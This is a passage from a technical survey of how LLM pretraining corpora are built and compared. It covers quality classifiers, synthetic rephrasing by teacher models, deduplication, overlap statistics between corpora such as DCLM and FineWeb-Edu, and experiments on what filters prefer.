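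The choice of rater seems to matter. NVIDIA trained its two classifiers on the same pages by the same method, but in a test on 13 snapshots, the one trained on Mixtral's ratings marked 9% of the tokens as high quality and the one trained on Nemotron-340B's marked 14%.

Filtered corpora are also used to train tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Lac and Wu (2026), in *NeoMME*, describe a model that encodes both text and images. They trained its tokenizer on FineWeb-Edu for English, a filtered version of FineWeb2 for 20 other languages, and Hugging Face's filtered mathematics data. A tokenizer gives single tokens to sequences that are common in its training text, so a quality filter can affect how a model splits words and phrases. This effect is probably small compared with that of the model's training corpus.

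### Teachers that write training text

A teacher model wrote about 30% of the Nemotron-CC corpus. Su and colleagues chose Mistral NeMo 12B, a fairly small model, because rephrasing a page requires less knowledge than writing one from scratch. It rewrote 403 billion tokens of low-quality text into 336 billion tokens in the style of Wikipedia, using a prompt from earlier work by Maini and colleagues.

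The teacher rewrote high-quality text more extensively, turning each document into a Wikipedia-style article, a set of questions and answers, a shorter passage, an extract of its main facts and an organised list. It made 1.5 trillion synthetic tokens from 451 billion real ones, while medium-quality text received no rewrites. The classifiers therefore determined which pages rephrasing would multiply more than threefold. If two developers share both a filter and a rephrasing method like this, the pages their filter favours will make up a far larger share of both corpora than they would through filtering alone.

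A year later, NVIDIA had kept the classifiers and prompts but changed the teacher. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B did all the new rephrasing of web text. NVIDIA also used the five prompts on text from the next quality level down, across 110 Common Crawl snapshots, which added 2.1 trillion tokens. Because the two generations of the corpus used different teachers, the guarantee that rewriting can't push sources further apart doesn't apply to them.

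NVIDIA also used Qwen3 to translate web pages from nine languages into English, then scored the translations with the Nemotron-CC classifiers. After training had begun, the team noticed that some uninformative pages, such as advertisements and everyday conversations, were getting high scores. For the released version, NVIDIA added a check by a language model, which removed about 10.6% of the tokens. The classifiers may give high scores to smooth, model-written English whatever its subject, since DCLM's reference set contains so much of it. Alternatively, translation may have removed the signs of an advertisement that the classifiers had learned to recognise.

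Rephrased web pages are only part of the synthetic text in *Nemotron 3 Nano*. Among the other contributions to its pretraining data,

- Microsoft's Phi-4 cleaned 428 billion tokens of web pages about programming,
- Qwen3 32B rewrote all the Python code in the collection and translated it into C++,
- a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B revised the articles of English Wikipedia,
- Qwen3-235B wrote 4.3 million advanced science questions with worked answers, about 32 billion tokens, and
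- DeepSeek-R1 answered collections of mathematics and programming problems.

The corpus has several teacher models, but one family of models wrote most of the items on this list. Its output even appears in the Wikipedia portion, which might otherwise count as a human source that many corpora share.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes NVIDIA's largest model, which has 550 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Filtered and synthetic web text made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion, or roughly 9 trillion in total. Qwen3 models again generated much of the new pretraining material, including 5.4 million summaries of court cases and a set of factual questions based on Wikipedia.

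For fine-tuning, the shorter stage of training in which a model learns to follow instructions and use tools, NVIDIA used different teacher models for different skills. DeepSeek-V3.2 generated about 370,000 sessions of work at a computer terminal. MiniMax 2.5 and GLM 5.1, both from Chinese companies, generated examples of difficult web searches. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, generated examples of shorter reasoning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* also lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 as a teacher. NVIDIA thus trained its models partly on the output of Qwen, GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek models, which compete with its own on benchmarks.

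A teacher can pass on political views as well as facts and style. In internal audits for *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA found that some teachers' reasoning and answers matched the positions of particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. It removed examples that matched patterns such as "our nation" or "our values". These patterns catch set phrases but would probably miss a slanted choice of facts. For the science questions, NVIDIA also filtered out the teacher's distinctive habits of expression. Both steps should make its data a little less like that of another developer who used the same teachers but did not filter their text.

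The closest match between two developers' recipes is between *Dicta-LM 3.0*, which describes a Hebrew model, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano*. For *Dicta-LM 3.0*, Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b to regenerate the answers in their reasoning data, including 250,000 mathematics conversations from a dataset that NVIDIA had released. NVIDIA also used gpt-oss-120b to write new answers to its mathematics problems. Where the problems coincide, both developers sampled from the same teacher with much the same prompts, so their answers would follow the same distribution apart from differences in settings and in which answers each developer accepted. This material is a small part of either model's training.

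Licences affect the choice of documents as well as teachers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* drew on OpenResearcher, a public collection of some 97,000 research sessions in which gpt-oss-120b searched an index of 15 million FineWeb documents. NVIDIA kept only the roughly 21,700 sessions whose sources were cleared for commercial use. The teacher was not an obstacle because gpt-oss, like Mixtral, Mistral NeMo and the open Qwen3 models, has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Developers who want to avoid legal trouble can still choose from many models, but they share a reason to choose from the same list.

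### Ten recipes compared

| Corpus or model | Raw source | Deduplication | Quality classifier | Who labelled its training data | Teacher for synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues, June 2024 | Common Crawl | Near-duplicates, within each snapshot | Its own | Llama 3 70B | None |
| DCLM, *DataComp-LM*, June 2024 | Common Crawl | Near-duplicates, in separate pieces | Its own | No ratings; reference set of OpenHermes 2.5 and Reddit answers | None |
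| CCI3.0-HQ, Wang and colleagues, October 2024 | Chinese news, social media and blogs | Near-duplicates, across the whole corpus | Its own, by the FineWeb-Edu method | Qwen2 72B | None |
| Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues, December 2024 | Common Crawl | Near-duplicates, across the whole corpus; repeated passages, in pieces | DCLM's and two of its own | As for DCLM; Mixtral 8x22B; Nemotron-340B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
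| SmolLM2 (English web text), Ben Allal and colleagues, February 2025 | Common Crawl | Inherited from FineWeb-Edu and DCLM | FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's | As for those two | None |
| GneissWeb, Emami Gohari and colleagues, February 2025 | Common Crawl, by way of FineWeb | Inherited from FineWeb; then repeated passages, in pieces | DCLM's and one of its own, with other filters | As for DCLM; Mixtral 8x22B ratings and Mixtral 8x7B text | None |
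| *Nemotron 3 Nano* (English web text), December 2025 | Common Crawl | As in Nemotron-CC | As in Nemotron-CC | As in Nemotron-CC | Qwen3-30B-A3B for the new text |
| Dicta-LM 3.0 24B (English text), Shmidman and colleagues, February 2026 | Common Crawl | Inherited from Nemotron-CC and FineWeb-Edu | Inherited from the same two | As for those two | Inherited from Nemotron-CC; gpt-oss-120b in fine-tuning |
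| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (web text), June 2026 | Common Crawl | Adapted from earlier Nemotron 3 models | Adapted from earlier Nemotron 3 models | Adapted from earlier Nemotron 3 models | Several, mainly Qwen3 for new pretraining text |
| OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues, September 2026 | Mostly Common Crawl, with code and scientific papers | Inherited; none between DCLM and FineWeb-Edu | FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's | As for those two | None |

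DCLM's classifier helped select text for eight of the ten recipes in the table. All except DCLM use a language model's ratings of educational value somewhere in the filtering. The ten are not a random sample. Three come from NVIDIA and two from Hugging Face, and developers who publish detailed recipes are probably more likely than others to use public tools. The table is good evidence that sharing is common among open recipes, but it does not show how common it is across the industry.

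Published recipes differ more in deduplication than in their classifiers. Su and colleagues estimate that about 80% of both FineWeb-Edu and DCLM is near-duplicates, which leaves about 0.2 trillion distinct tokens in FineWeb-Edu and 1 trillion in DCLM. Nemotron-CC has 4.4 trillion distinct tokens of real text, because NVIDIA removed near-duplicates across all snapshots at once. Two developers who agree completely on which pages are good can therefore still give those pages very different weights.

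### Tracing one model back to its sources

OPEN-1B is a good model to trace because Gensyn published everything that went into it. It is a small model trained on 400 billion tokens, and anyone can rerun a single step of its training on ordinary hardware and get the same numbers. This audit establishes that the model came from the published data, but the data's own history starts well before training.

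DCLM supplies 66.7% of the mixture, FineWeb-Edu 13.3%, a code collection called The Stack v2 12%, and a scientific collection called Proof-Pile-2 the remaining 8%. Each of these leads further back:

- DCLM leads to Common Crawl for its pages, and to OpenHermes 2.5 and Reddit for the standard by which its developers chose them.
- FineWeb-Edu leads to Common Crawl as well, and to Llama 3 for the ratings.
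- The Stack v2 leads to the Software Heritage archive of source code. Gensyn kept the files with permissive licences.
- Proof-Pile-2 combines scientific papers, a set of mathematical web pages called OpenWebMath and mathematical code, in the ratio 29:15:11. OpenWebMath comes from Common Crawl too.

About 2% of the mixture is OpenWebMath, which also comes from Common Crawl, so Common Crawl accounts for about 82% of the total. Four fifths of the tokens passed a filter trained on the output of a language model, either Llama 3's ratings or the largely GPT-4-written text in OpenHermes. Gensyn chose which corpora to combine, how to weight them and a few simple restrictions, such as the licences for code. It did not rate pages or generate text with a teacher model. It also did not remove duplicates between DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, so a page that both filters accepted can appear twice.

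The quality ratings cannot be traced back further than GPT-4 and Llama 3, because OpenAI and Meta have not released those models' training data. Either model may have learned to rate pages partly from text that an earlier filter had selected.

We can also use the published proportions to compare OPEN-1B with SmolLM2. FineWeb-Edu makes up about 17% of OPEN-1B's general web text, against 60% in the mixture that Ben Allal and colleagues chose for SmolLM2, and DCLM makes up the rest in both cases. Write *F* and *D* for the distributions of the two corpora, with texts weighted by length. If both developers drew their shares at random, the difference between their web mixtures is

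(0.60 − 0.17) × (*F* − *D*).

The total variation distance between the mixtures is therefore 0.43 times the distance between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, so it can't exceed 0.43. The two companies worked separately and more than a year apart, but their web text could not have been entirely different. It could still differ a good deal, even though both used the same two downloads.

Most models can't be traced this far. Dicta-LM's 24-billion-parameter version starts from Mistral Small 3.1, whose training data Mistral has not published. Shmidman and colleagues trained it further on about 100 billion tokens of Hebrew and 30 billion of English. The Hebrew includes web crawls, social media posts and books they scanned themselves, and the English is half Nemotron-CC and half FineWeb-Edu. The 12-billion-parameter version starts from an NVIDIA model that had already trained on Nemotron-CC, and all the English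 in its further training comes from the same dataset.

Dicta's three sizes thus share much of their Hebrew text but are built on base models from three different companies, the third being Alibaba's Qwen3. For the 24-billion version, the added text is visible but much smaller than Mistral's original training data, which outsiders can't inspect. If this version's errors resembled those of an NVIDIA model, the cause could be the shared English data or something in Mistral's unpublished corpus.

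### Undisclosed sources and the limits of recipes

Some dependencies may not appear in any report. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, which its terms of use forbid for competing products. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published that September, DeepSeek denied deliberately including text from OpenAI's models in pretraining, but acknowledged that many of the web pages it had crawled contained answers written by those models.

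The two accounts are partly compatible. Whether a developer copies a rival's answers on purpose or collects them from the web, the recipe omits a teacher. Anyone who uses a recent crawl can collect such answers. An unlisted teacher can also influence a model through the permitted use of another model's answers. NVIDIA openly used DeepSeek-R1's answers, so anything R1 had absorbed from OpenAI's models could have reached *Nemotron 3 Nano*, even though NVIDIA's report names DeepSeek as the teacher.

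Closed laboratories disclose far less. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish companies that offer only access to a model, those that also release its weights, and those that publish the data and recipe as well. Nearly all the evidence about shared filters comes from companies that publish their data and recipes, but many of the most widely used models come from companies that offer only access. These companies may use the same public classifiers, build private ones by the same method, or do something else. They can afford to build their own tools, which is a reason to expect less sharing, but they also recruit from the same field and test on many of the same benchmarks.

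Even a fully published recipe is weak evidence about the text it produces. DCLM's classifier has a different effect when it is the only filter than when a page can also get in through either of two other classifiers. Llama 3, Mixtral and Qwen2 may give high scores to different pages even with the same prompt. In a Common Crawl snapshot that Su and colleagues examined, the two classifiers that appear most often in the table agreed on only about 10% of the documents that at least one of them rated as high quality.

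## How much finished corpora overlap and how easily they are told apart

Overlap figures need a baseline for what chance would produce, and so do tests of how easily a classifier can tell two corpora apart. If two filters each kept about a tenth of a crawl and chose independently, about 5% of the documents kept by either would be kept by both. An overlap of 10% would therefore be about twice the chance level.

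### Pages that both classifiers choose

Su and colleagues applied the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers to one Common Crawl snapshot from 2021. They found 11.36 million documents that at least one classifier rated as high quality.

| Rated high by | Documents | Share of the 11.36 million |
|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers | 1,152,821 | 10.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu's only | 4,022,294 | 35.4% |
| DCLM's only | 6,184,540 | 54.4% |

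The DCLM classifier chose 7.3 million documents and the FineWeb-Edu classifier chose 5.2 million. Even if DCLM's choices had included all of FineWeb-Edu's, the overlap would have been about 70%, compared with the actual 10.1%. The overlap is easier to interpret as a share of each selection. The shared documents made up about 22% of FineWeb-Edu's choices and about 16% of DCLM's.

If the two classifiers chose pages independently, each overlap would equal the other classifier's keep rate. Across 13 snapshots that include this one, Su and colleagues report keep rates of 8% of tokens for FineWeb-Edu and 11% for DCLM. The overlaps expected by chance are therefore 11% of FineWeb-Edu's selections and 8% of DCLM's, and the real ones are twice as high. This baseline is rough because it uses shares of tokens, not documents. High-scoring pages are probably longer than average. If so, the classifiers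 kept a smaller share of documents than of tokens, and the true excess over chance is larger.

The two classifiers therefore agree more than chance predicts, but they may agree only about which pages are junk. If both rejected the same half of the snapshot and chose independently from the rest, the expected overlaps would double to 22% and 16%, the figures Su and colleagues found. The counts can't show whether this happened. Still, the overlaps are small enough that two developers who start from the same crawl and use different classifiers will end up with mostly different pages.

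The classifiers also favour different websites. Su and colleagues listed the 1,000 web domains that supplied the most high-scoring pages to each selection, and 368 domains were on both lists. The blogging site wordpress.com came first on both. After that, FineWeb-Edu's list had thefreedictionary.com, Stack Exchange and Britannica, while DCLM's had Stack Exchange and the blogging sites LiveJournal and Medium. NASA and *Science* magazine were among FineWeb-Edu's top 20, and fan fiction and film databases were among DCLM's. These differences are roughly as expected, since FineWeb-Edu's filter selects for school lessons and DCLM's for text resembling Reddit answers.

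By chance alone, two corpora would overlap far more in their domains than in their pages. Two random samples of several million pages would share most of their top 1,000 domains, because the largest sites would supply the most pages to both. So 368 shared domains is low, and some of those may be on both lists only because they are so large.

*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) helps explain why the differences show up at the level of whole sites. Ostendorff scored 3 million pages from about 530,000 hosts (a host is roughly one website) with ten classifiers, including DCLM's and a faster copy of FineWeb-Edu's. For each classifier, 43% to 62% of the variation in scores was between hosts rather than between pages of the same host. A classifier that gives one page of a site a high score will therefore tend to score the site's other pages highly, and two classifiers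 with different criteria can disagree about many pages of a site at once.

Some disagreements between quality classifiers have little to do with quality. In Ostendorff's sample, DCLM's classifier gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English ones 0.0005, although its developers trained it on English text. One of the Nemotron-CC classifiers scored English hosts higher, with a median of 0.49 compared with 0.37 for non-English ones. English corpora go through a language filter first, so this difference probably affects only the foreign or mixed-language pages that get past it.

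### Duplicates within and between corpora

Comparing two finished corpora is harder than comparing two classifiers on one snapshot, partly because each corpus contains so much duplicate text. *Zyda-2* (Tokpanov, Glorioso and colleagues, 2024) describes how Zyphra, an AI company, built a corpus of 5 trillion tokens from existing ones. When Zyphra fully deduplicated DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, it found that about 80% of each was internal duplicates. This matches the estimate used by Su and colleagues, who also put the distinct text in the looser version of FineWeb-Edu at 1.1 trillion of its 5.4 trillion tokens. That version lowers the cut-off score from 3 to 2, as Emami Gohari and colleagues explain.

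Dividing total tokens by distinct tokens gives an average of about four copies of each text in DCLM and six in FineWeb-Edu, but the number of copies varies widely between texts. Most of the highly repeated samples that the Zyphra team looked at were standard introductions or other features of websites, and the most frequent duplicate in DCLM was a spam message. A measure of overlap that counts every copy can therefore depend heavily on a few unwanted texts.

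The team also noticed that a quality classifier often gave very different scores to copies that differed only slightly. If the classifier is that unstable, two developers using it could make different decisions about the same page because their text extractors produced slightly different versions of it. The team acknowledged that the scores might instead have differed because their deduplication program had matched some documents that were not duplicates.

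Zyphra removed from DCLM every document that had a near-duplicate in the looser version of FineWeb-Edu, which shrank DCLM by 13%, from 3.85 trillion tokens to 3.35 trillion. This loss is surprisingly small, given that Su and colleagues found that 16% of the pages DCLM's classifier chose also scored at least 3 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. That score is the cutoff for the strict version of FineWeb-Edu, and the looser version contains four times as much text. Differences in extraction probably hid some matches, because DCLM extracts text with resiliparse and FineWeb uses trafilatura, while Zyphra counted two documents as duplicates only if they shared roughly 85% of their 25-character sequences.

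The number of duplicates found depends heavily on how similar two documents must be to count as the same. *Zyda* (Tokpanov, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier corpus that Zyphra built in the same way and deduplicated at two levels of similarity.

| Component | Tokens at the start | Left at 80% similarity | Left at 40% similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 580 billion | 569 billion | 565 billion |
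| SlimPajama | 605 billion | 355 billion | 242 billion |
| C4 | 174 billion | 157 billion | 118 billion |
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 24 billion | 20 billion | 5 billion |

The losses include some text that Zyphra's rules filtered out first, and duplicates within each component as well as between them. But the last two columns differ only in the threshold. Lowering it from 80% to 40% triples the loss from C4 and removes most of the remaining arXiv papers. At 40%, the program began to match copies of the same paper that different collections had formatted differently, especially between the arXiv papers and peS2o, another collection of academic papers. *What's In My Big Data? (2023)* compared the texts of several older corpora and found no document from peS2o in any of the others, though it said they probably shared some papers. So the measured overlap between two collections of papers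 can range from zero to most of the smaller one, depending on how overlap is defined.

The table also shows why the share a corpus lost is a poor measure of how much it overlaps with others. At the lower threshold, RefinedWeb lost 3% and SlimPajama lost 60%, largely because Zyphra ranked RefinedWeb higher and kept its copy of any document the two had in common. With the opposite ranking, RefinedWeb would have lost those documents instead.

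Some overlap comes from one corpus containing another. *What's In My Big Data?* found that half of the distinct documents in RedPajama, an open corpus on which SlimPajama is based, came from C4. RedPajama's developers had included C4 as a source, so this overlap doesn't reflect two separate decisions to keep the same pages. The Zyphra team was not surprised to find duplicates in its first corpus, because almost all open corpora come from Common Crawl and have gone through similar filters. We can't tell from deduplication figures how much each of these causes contributes.

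The overlap may be larger in languages with fewer developers and less text. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) combined seven Arabic corpora, filtered out obvious junk and then deduplicated them together, which removed 41% of the tokens. The figures for Turkish and Hindi were 45% and 42%. About 30% of the remaining Arabic text came from documents found in at least two of the corpora.

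One of the Arabic corpora, ArabicWeb24, kept 94% of its documents after this joint deduplication, while FineWeb2 kept 56%. Both come from Common Crawl, and Alrashed and Orabona suggest that ArabicWeb24's developers kept good pages that other recipes usually discard. If so, a different filtering recipe can produce a largely separate corpus from the same raw source. But the program always kept the first copy it found, so ArabicWeb24's figure may be high partly because it was processed early.

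Alrashed and Orabona used the overlap as a quality filter. They treated each corpus as an independent vote on a document and kept the documents with at least two votes. The votes aren't always independent, however. C4 and CulturaX share more than 9 billion Arabic tokens, but CulturaX's developers built it partly from the multilingual version of C4, so a vote from CulturaX may just repeat C4's. A model trained on the filtered documents still scored 0.161 on average, compared with 0.154 for a model trained on ArabicWeb24, the best single corpus. Agreement between corpora can therefore be a useful sign of quality even when it is poor evidence that their developers judged the documents independently.

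### Telling corpora apart

Two corpora that share few pages may still contain much the same kind of text. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, tested this by training a classifier to identify which corpus a text came from. The classifier was a small language model with 160 million parameters. They trained it on 160 million tokens from each corpus and tested it on 8,192 new texts from each.

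The model identified the source of texts from C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb with 74.8% accuracy, against 33.3% by chance. All three corpora come from Common Crawl and were made with similar rules and deduplication, without a quality classifier. Accuracy rose to 94.1% for C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. Mansour and Heckel also tested every pair of seven corpora. For some of their results, the third column below gives the smallest total variation distance that the accuracy allows, using the earlier relation between the two.

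| Pair | Accuracy | Distance is at least |
|---|---|---|
| C4 and DolmaCC | 69.4% | 0.39 |
| FineWeb and RefinedWeb | 75.5% | 0.51 |
| FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu | 78.1% | 0.56 |
| C4 and FineWeb | 87.4% | 0.75 |
| DolmaCC and RedPajama-V2 | 90.9% | 0.82 |
| DCLM and FineWeb-Edu | 98.5% | 0.97 |

People find the task much harder. Two machine-learning researchers looked at several texts from C4 and FineWeb, then tried to identify the source of 50 new ones from each. They averaged 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The test was small, and the researchers had seen only a handful of examples, while the model had trained on hundreds of millions of tokens.

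These results suggest that filtered web corpora are not all nearly the same. DCLM and FineWeb-Edu can be told apart almost perfectly, even though both developers used quality classifiers that depend on a language model's output. But being able to tell two corpora apart is poor evidence that they are independent. Every document in FineWeb-Edu is also in FineWeb, yet the model could still tell the two apart 78% of the time.

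For that pair, we can also calculate the accuracy of the best possible classifier. It would label a text "FineWeb-Edu" whenever FineWeb-Edu's filter would have kept it. It would be right about every text from FineWeb-Edu and wrong only about the roughly 9% of FineWeb that passes the filter, for an accuracy of about 95%. The true distance is therefore about 0.91, far above the 0.56 that the test could establish. The other distances in the table may also be underestimates, since a much larger classifier reached 82% accuracy on C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, compared with 73% for the small one, when both had half the usual training data.

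Part of the accuracy on DCLM probably comes from formatting. Resiliparse, the tool that extracted DCLM's text, very often puts line breaks between sentences, which makes DCLM easy to recognise. If two developers kept the same million web pages, but one used an extractor that left a blank line after every sentence, a classifier could tell their corpora apart almost every time, even though both contained the same words.

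To see how much formatting matters, Mansour and Heckel removed all line breaks, list markers and extra spaces from C4 and FineWeb. Accuracy in telling the two corpora apart fell from 87.4% to 72.4%. Rewriting the texts with a language model also lowered accuracy. A simple classifier that used only word frequencies, not word order, reached 63.5%. Formatting therefore accounts for much of the difference between these two corpora, but their vocabulary and content also differ.

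Corpora with similar recipes differ fairly little in subject matter. Mansour and Heckel had GPT-4o-mini sort a sample from each corpus into 13 broad topics. The proportions were close among C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, and also between DolmaCC and RedPajama-V2. DolmaCC and RedPajama-V2 are large collections of Common Crawl text, divided into three parts by perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia, as in CCNet. Mansour and Heckel left out the least Wikipedia-like part of each. DolmaCC, RedPajama-V2, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu all contained much less advertising than C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, which use neither a perplexity filter nor a quality classifier. FineWeb-Edu had far more science and education.

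The shared perplexity filter seems to have given DolmaCC and RedPajama-V2 a similar mix of topics, yet the model still told them apart 90.9% of the time. It was much less accurate at separating DolmaCC from C4, which has no such filter. These results roughly match the theory of selection, in which a shared filter can even out the mix of topics without changing the surviving texts. We can't say how much of the similarity in topics is due to the filter without comparing the same two corpora before filtering. The thirteen topic categories are also very coarse, so there could be large differences within a topic such as science.

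Corpora are easier to tell apart when a classifier sees more text at once, because small differences add up. When Mansour and Heckel joined several texts from the same corpus into passages of 2,048 tokens, their classifier's accuracy in distinguishing C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb rose from 74.8% to 95.2%. With enough text, a classifier could presumably separate almost any two corpora that differ at all, so accuracy on single texts is a better measure of how different the corpora are.

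Low accuracy can also be a sign of shared sources. Mansour and Heckel warn that their method has trouble with corpora that combine the same sources in different proportions. For example, the web portions of SmolLM2 and OPEN-1B both consist of DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. The distance between the two portions is at most 0.43, so even the best possible classifier could tell which one a text came from only about 72% of the time, although it could separate DCLM from FineWeb-Edu almost without error.

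### How well one corpus prepares a model for another

Another way to compare corpora is to train a model on one and see how well it predicts text from another. Mansour and Heckel trained a separate small language model on 3.2 billion tokens from each of the seven corpora, and another on an equal mixture of all seven. They measured each model's perplexity on new text. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

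| Text to predict | Trained on C4 | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on DCLM | Trained on FineWeb-Edu | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 30.5 | 34.2 | 41.2 | 43.5 | 32.8 |
| FineWeb | 39.2 | 34.4 | 41.4 | 45.1 | 34.8 |
| DCLM | 54.8 | 53.1 | 32.3 | 57.2 | 33.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 31.4 | 28.9 | 28.9 | 23.7 | 26.4 |

On each corpus, the model trained on it had the lowest perplexity, and some of the gaps are large. On DCLM's text, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a perplexity of 57.2, compared with 32.3 for the model trained on DCLM. The gap was smaller on FineWeb-Edu's text, where the DCLM model had a perplexity of 28.9 and the FineWeb-Edu model 23.7. Both gaps are wider than they should be if the two corpora were close to interchangeable.

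Every model that had not trained on DCLM had high perplexity on its text, perhaps again partly because of its line breaks. A model that has rarely seen breaks between sentences will give each one a low probability, which raises the perplexity. The mixture results give this explanation some support. Only a seventh of the mixture came from DCLM, but the model trained on the mixture reached a perplexity of 33.4 on DCLM's text, almost as good as the model trained only on DCLM. This suggests that much of the gap is due to something a model can learn from relatively little text, such as a formatting habit.

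Other pairs are more alike than one would expect from how well a classifier separates them. The model trained on RefinedWeb predicted FineWeb's text nearly as well as FineWeb's own model did (perplexity 35.2 versus 34.4), although the classifier could tell the two corpora apart three times out of four. The two might be near substitutes for a developer choosing between them.

The model trained on the mixture came second on each of the seven corpora and did best on two outside tests: a set of good Wikipedia articles and Paloma, a benchmark that includes tweets, code and academic writing. All the models saw the same number of tokens, so the corpora must differ somewhat for the model to gain from mixing them.

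Formatting can't explain the differences that Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, found in word frequencies, because they removed punctuation and line breaks before counting. They compared C4, DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and an older corpus called OpenWebText with the vocabulary of standard benchmarks. All four corpora contained nearly every benchmark word but used the words with different frequencies. The measure was cross-entropy,

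−Σ *Q*(*w*) log *P*(*w*),

where *Q*(*w*) is the frequency of word *w* in the benchmark and *P*(*w*) its frequency in the corpus. It is low when the benchmark's common words are also common in the corpus.

To see whether these differences mattered, Kim and colleagues trained models with 3.36 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens each of C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. On all eight benchmarks in this comparison, corpora with lower cross-entropy produced more accurate models. FineWeb-Edu was closest to the science and knowledge tests, and DCLM was closest to two tests of common sense. C4, the oldest of the three corpora and the only one without a quality classifier, was closest to the remaining two tests.

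Kim and colleagues also measured how much the figures vary by chance. Five random subsets of the same corpus had nearly the same cross-entropy, and smaller models trained on them had similar accuracy, so random sampling doesn't explain the differences between corpora. They caution that the corpora also differ in genre and curation, so the comparison alone can't show that word frequencies caused the differences in accuracy. When they selected documents from DCLM to match seven benchmarks more closely, accuracy on those seven rose steadily, but accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend.

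## What experiments show about the preferences of quality filters

Two quality classifiers can choose mostly different pages, as DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's do, and still share preferences. Both might favour science over gossip, for example, or tidy prose over chat. Such preferences are hard to see by comparing finished corpora, because the corpora also differ in extraction and deduplication. In an experiment, researchers can change only the reference set or the style of a page.

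### Moving away from the crawl

A developer who trains a classifier on a reference set usually hopes to get more text like it. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, the revised version of their Apple study. They filtered the RedPajama-V2 web crawl using several reference sets, including OpenOrca, a collection of answers written by GPT models, and KnowledgePile, which contains knowledge-rich web text. For each reference set, they kept smaller and smaller shares of the crawl and trained 350-million-parameter models on what remained, always with enough text that no page had to repeat.

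Models trained on more strictly filtered data generally scored higher on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science questions. But for most reference sets, the models' error in predicting the reference set fell at first and then rose as the filter became stricter. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, very strict filtering produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. Stricter filtering kept improving both measures only when ARC-Easy itself was the reference set.

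An invented example shows the reason. The reference set is 80% forum answers and 20% textbook pages, while the crawl is 20% forum answers, 1% textbook pages and 79% shopping pages. Textbook pages are twenty times as common in the reference set as in the crawl, and forum answers are only four times as common, so a classifier that ranks pages by this ratio puts textbook pages first.

| Share of the crawl kept | What remains | Distance from the reference set |
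|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% answers, 1% textbooks, 79% shopping | 0.79 |
| 21% | 95% answers, 5% textbooks | 0.15 |
| 1% | All textbooks | 0.80 |

The moderate filter brings the corpus close to the reference set by removing the shopping pages. The strict filter leaves the corpus slightly further from the reference set than it was before filtering.

The Apple team measured distance indirectly. If a model learned its training text perfectly, its average error on the reference set would be

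*H*(*R*) + KL(*R* ‖ *F*),

where *R* is the reference set's distribution and *F* the filtered corpus's. *H*(*R*) is the entropy of the reference set, which no filter changes, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far two distributions differ. Small models fall well short of perfect learning, so the error is only a rough guide to the distance.

A further test supports this explanation. Nait Saada and colleagues sorted KnowledgePile into ten parts by classifier score. As they tightened the filter, the models became steadily better at predicting the top-scoring part and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring one. In effect, the filter had selected the part of the reference set least like the crawl, which was also the part closest to ARC-Easy.

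If two developers with different reference sets both start from Common Crawl, this mechanism makes both classifiers give lower scores to the kinds of text that are abundant there. Both corpora therefore move away from the same starting point, but the ranking does not necessarily bring them to the same place.

In the Apple experiments, models trained on data selected by importance sampling predicted OpenOrca better but scored lower on the benchmark than models trained on data selected by the classifier. Developers who care about benchmarks therefore have little reason to switch to importance sampling.

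The team also tested whether training on the reference set itself would work best if the set were large enough. They built a large reference set from the 20% of the crawl that the OpenOrca classifier scored highest. They then used this set as the reference for a second classifier and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the top 1% scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the large reference set. However, the second selection was also stricter, and the reference set was itself filtered web text, so the result is weaker evidence about reference sets that people assemble by hand.

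### The mix of topics and formats

A filter can raise benchmark scores by changing the proportions of different kinds of page or by picking better pages within each kind. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in *Organize the Web*. They had Llama 3.1 405B label each web page with one of 24 topics, such as health, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or comment section. They then trained small classifiers to label a 200-billion-token Common Crawl corpus that they had already cleaned with rules and deduplicated.

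They used FineWeb-Edu's filter and, separately, DCLM's to select 29 billion tokens from this corpus. They also made an imitation of each selection, with the same proportions of every topic and format but with pages drawn at random within those categories. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on each of the four datasets.

| Training text | MMLU | Average of nine tests | Perplexity on held-out text |
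|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned crawl | 30.3% | 51.6% | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu's filter | 34.3% | 54.2% | 14.7 |
| Imitation of FineWeb-Edu's mix | 33.2% | 53.8% | 12.9 |
| DCLM's filter | 33.4% | 55.1% | 14.0 |
| Imitation of DCLM's mix | 32.0% | 52.8% | 12.5 |

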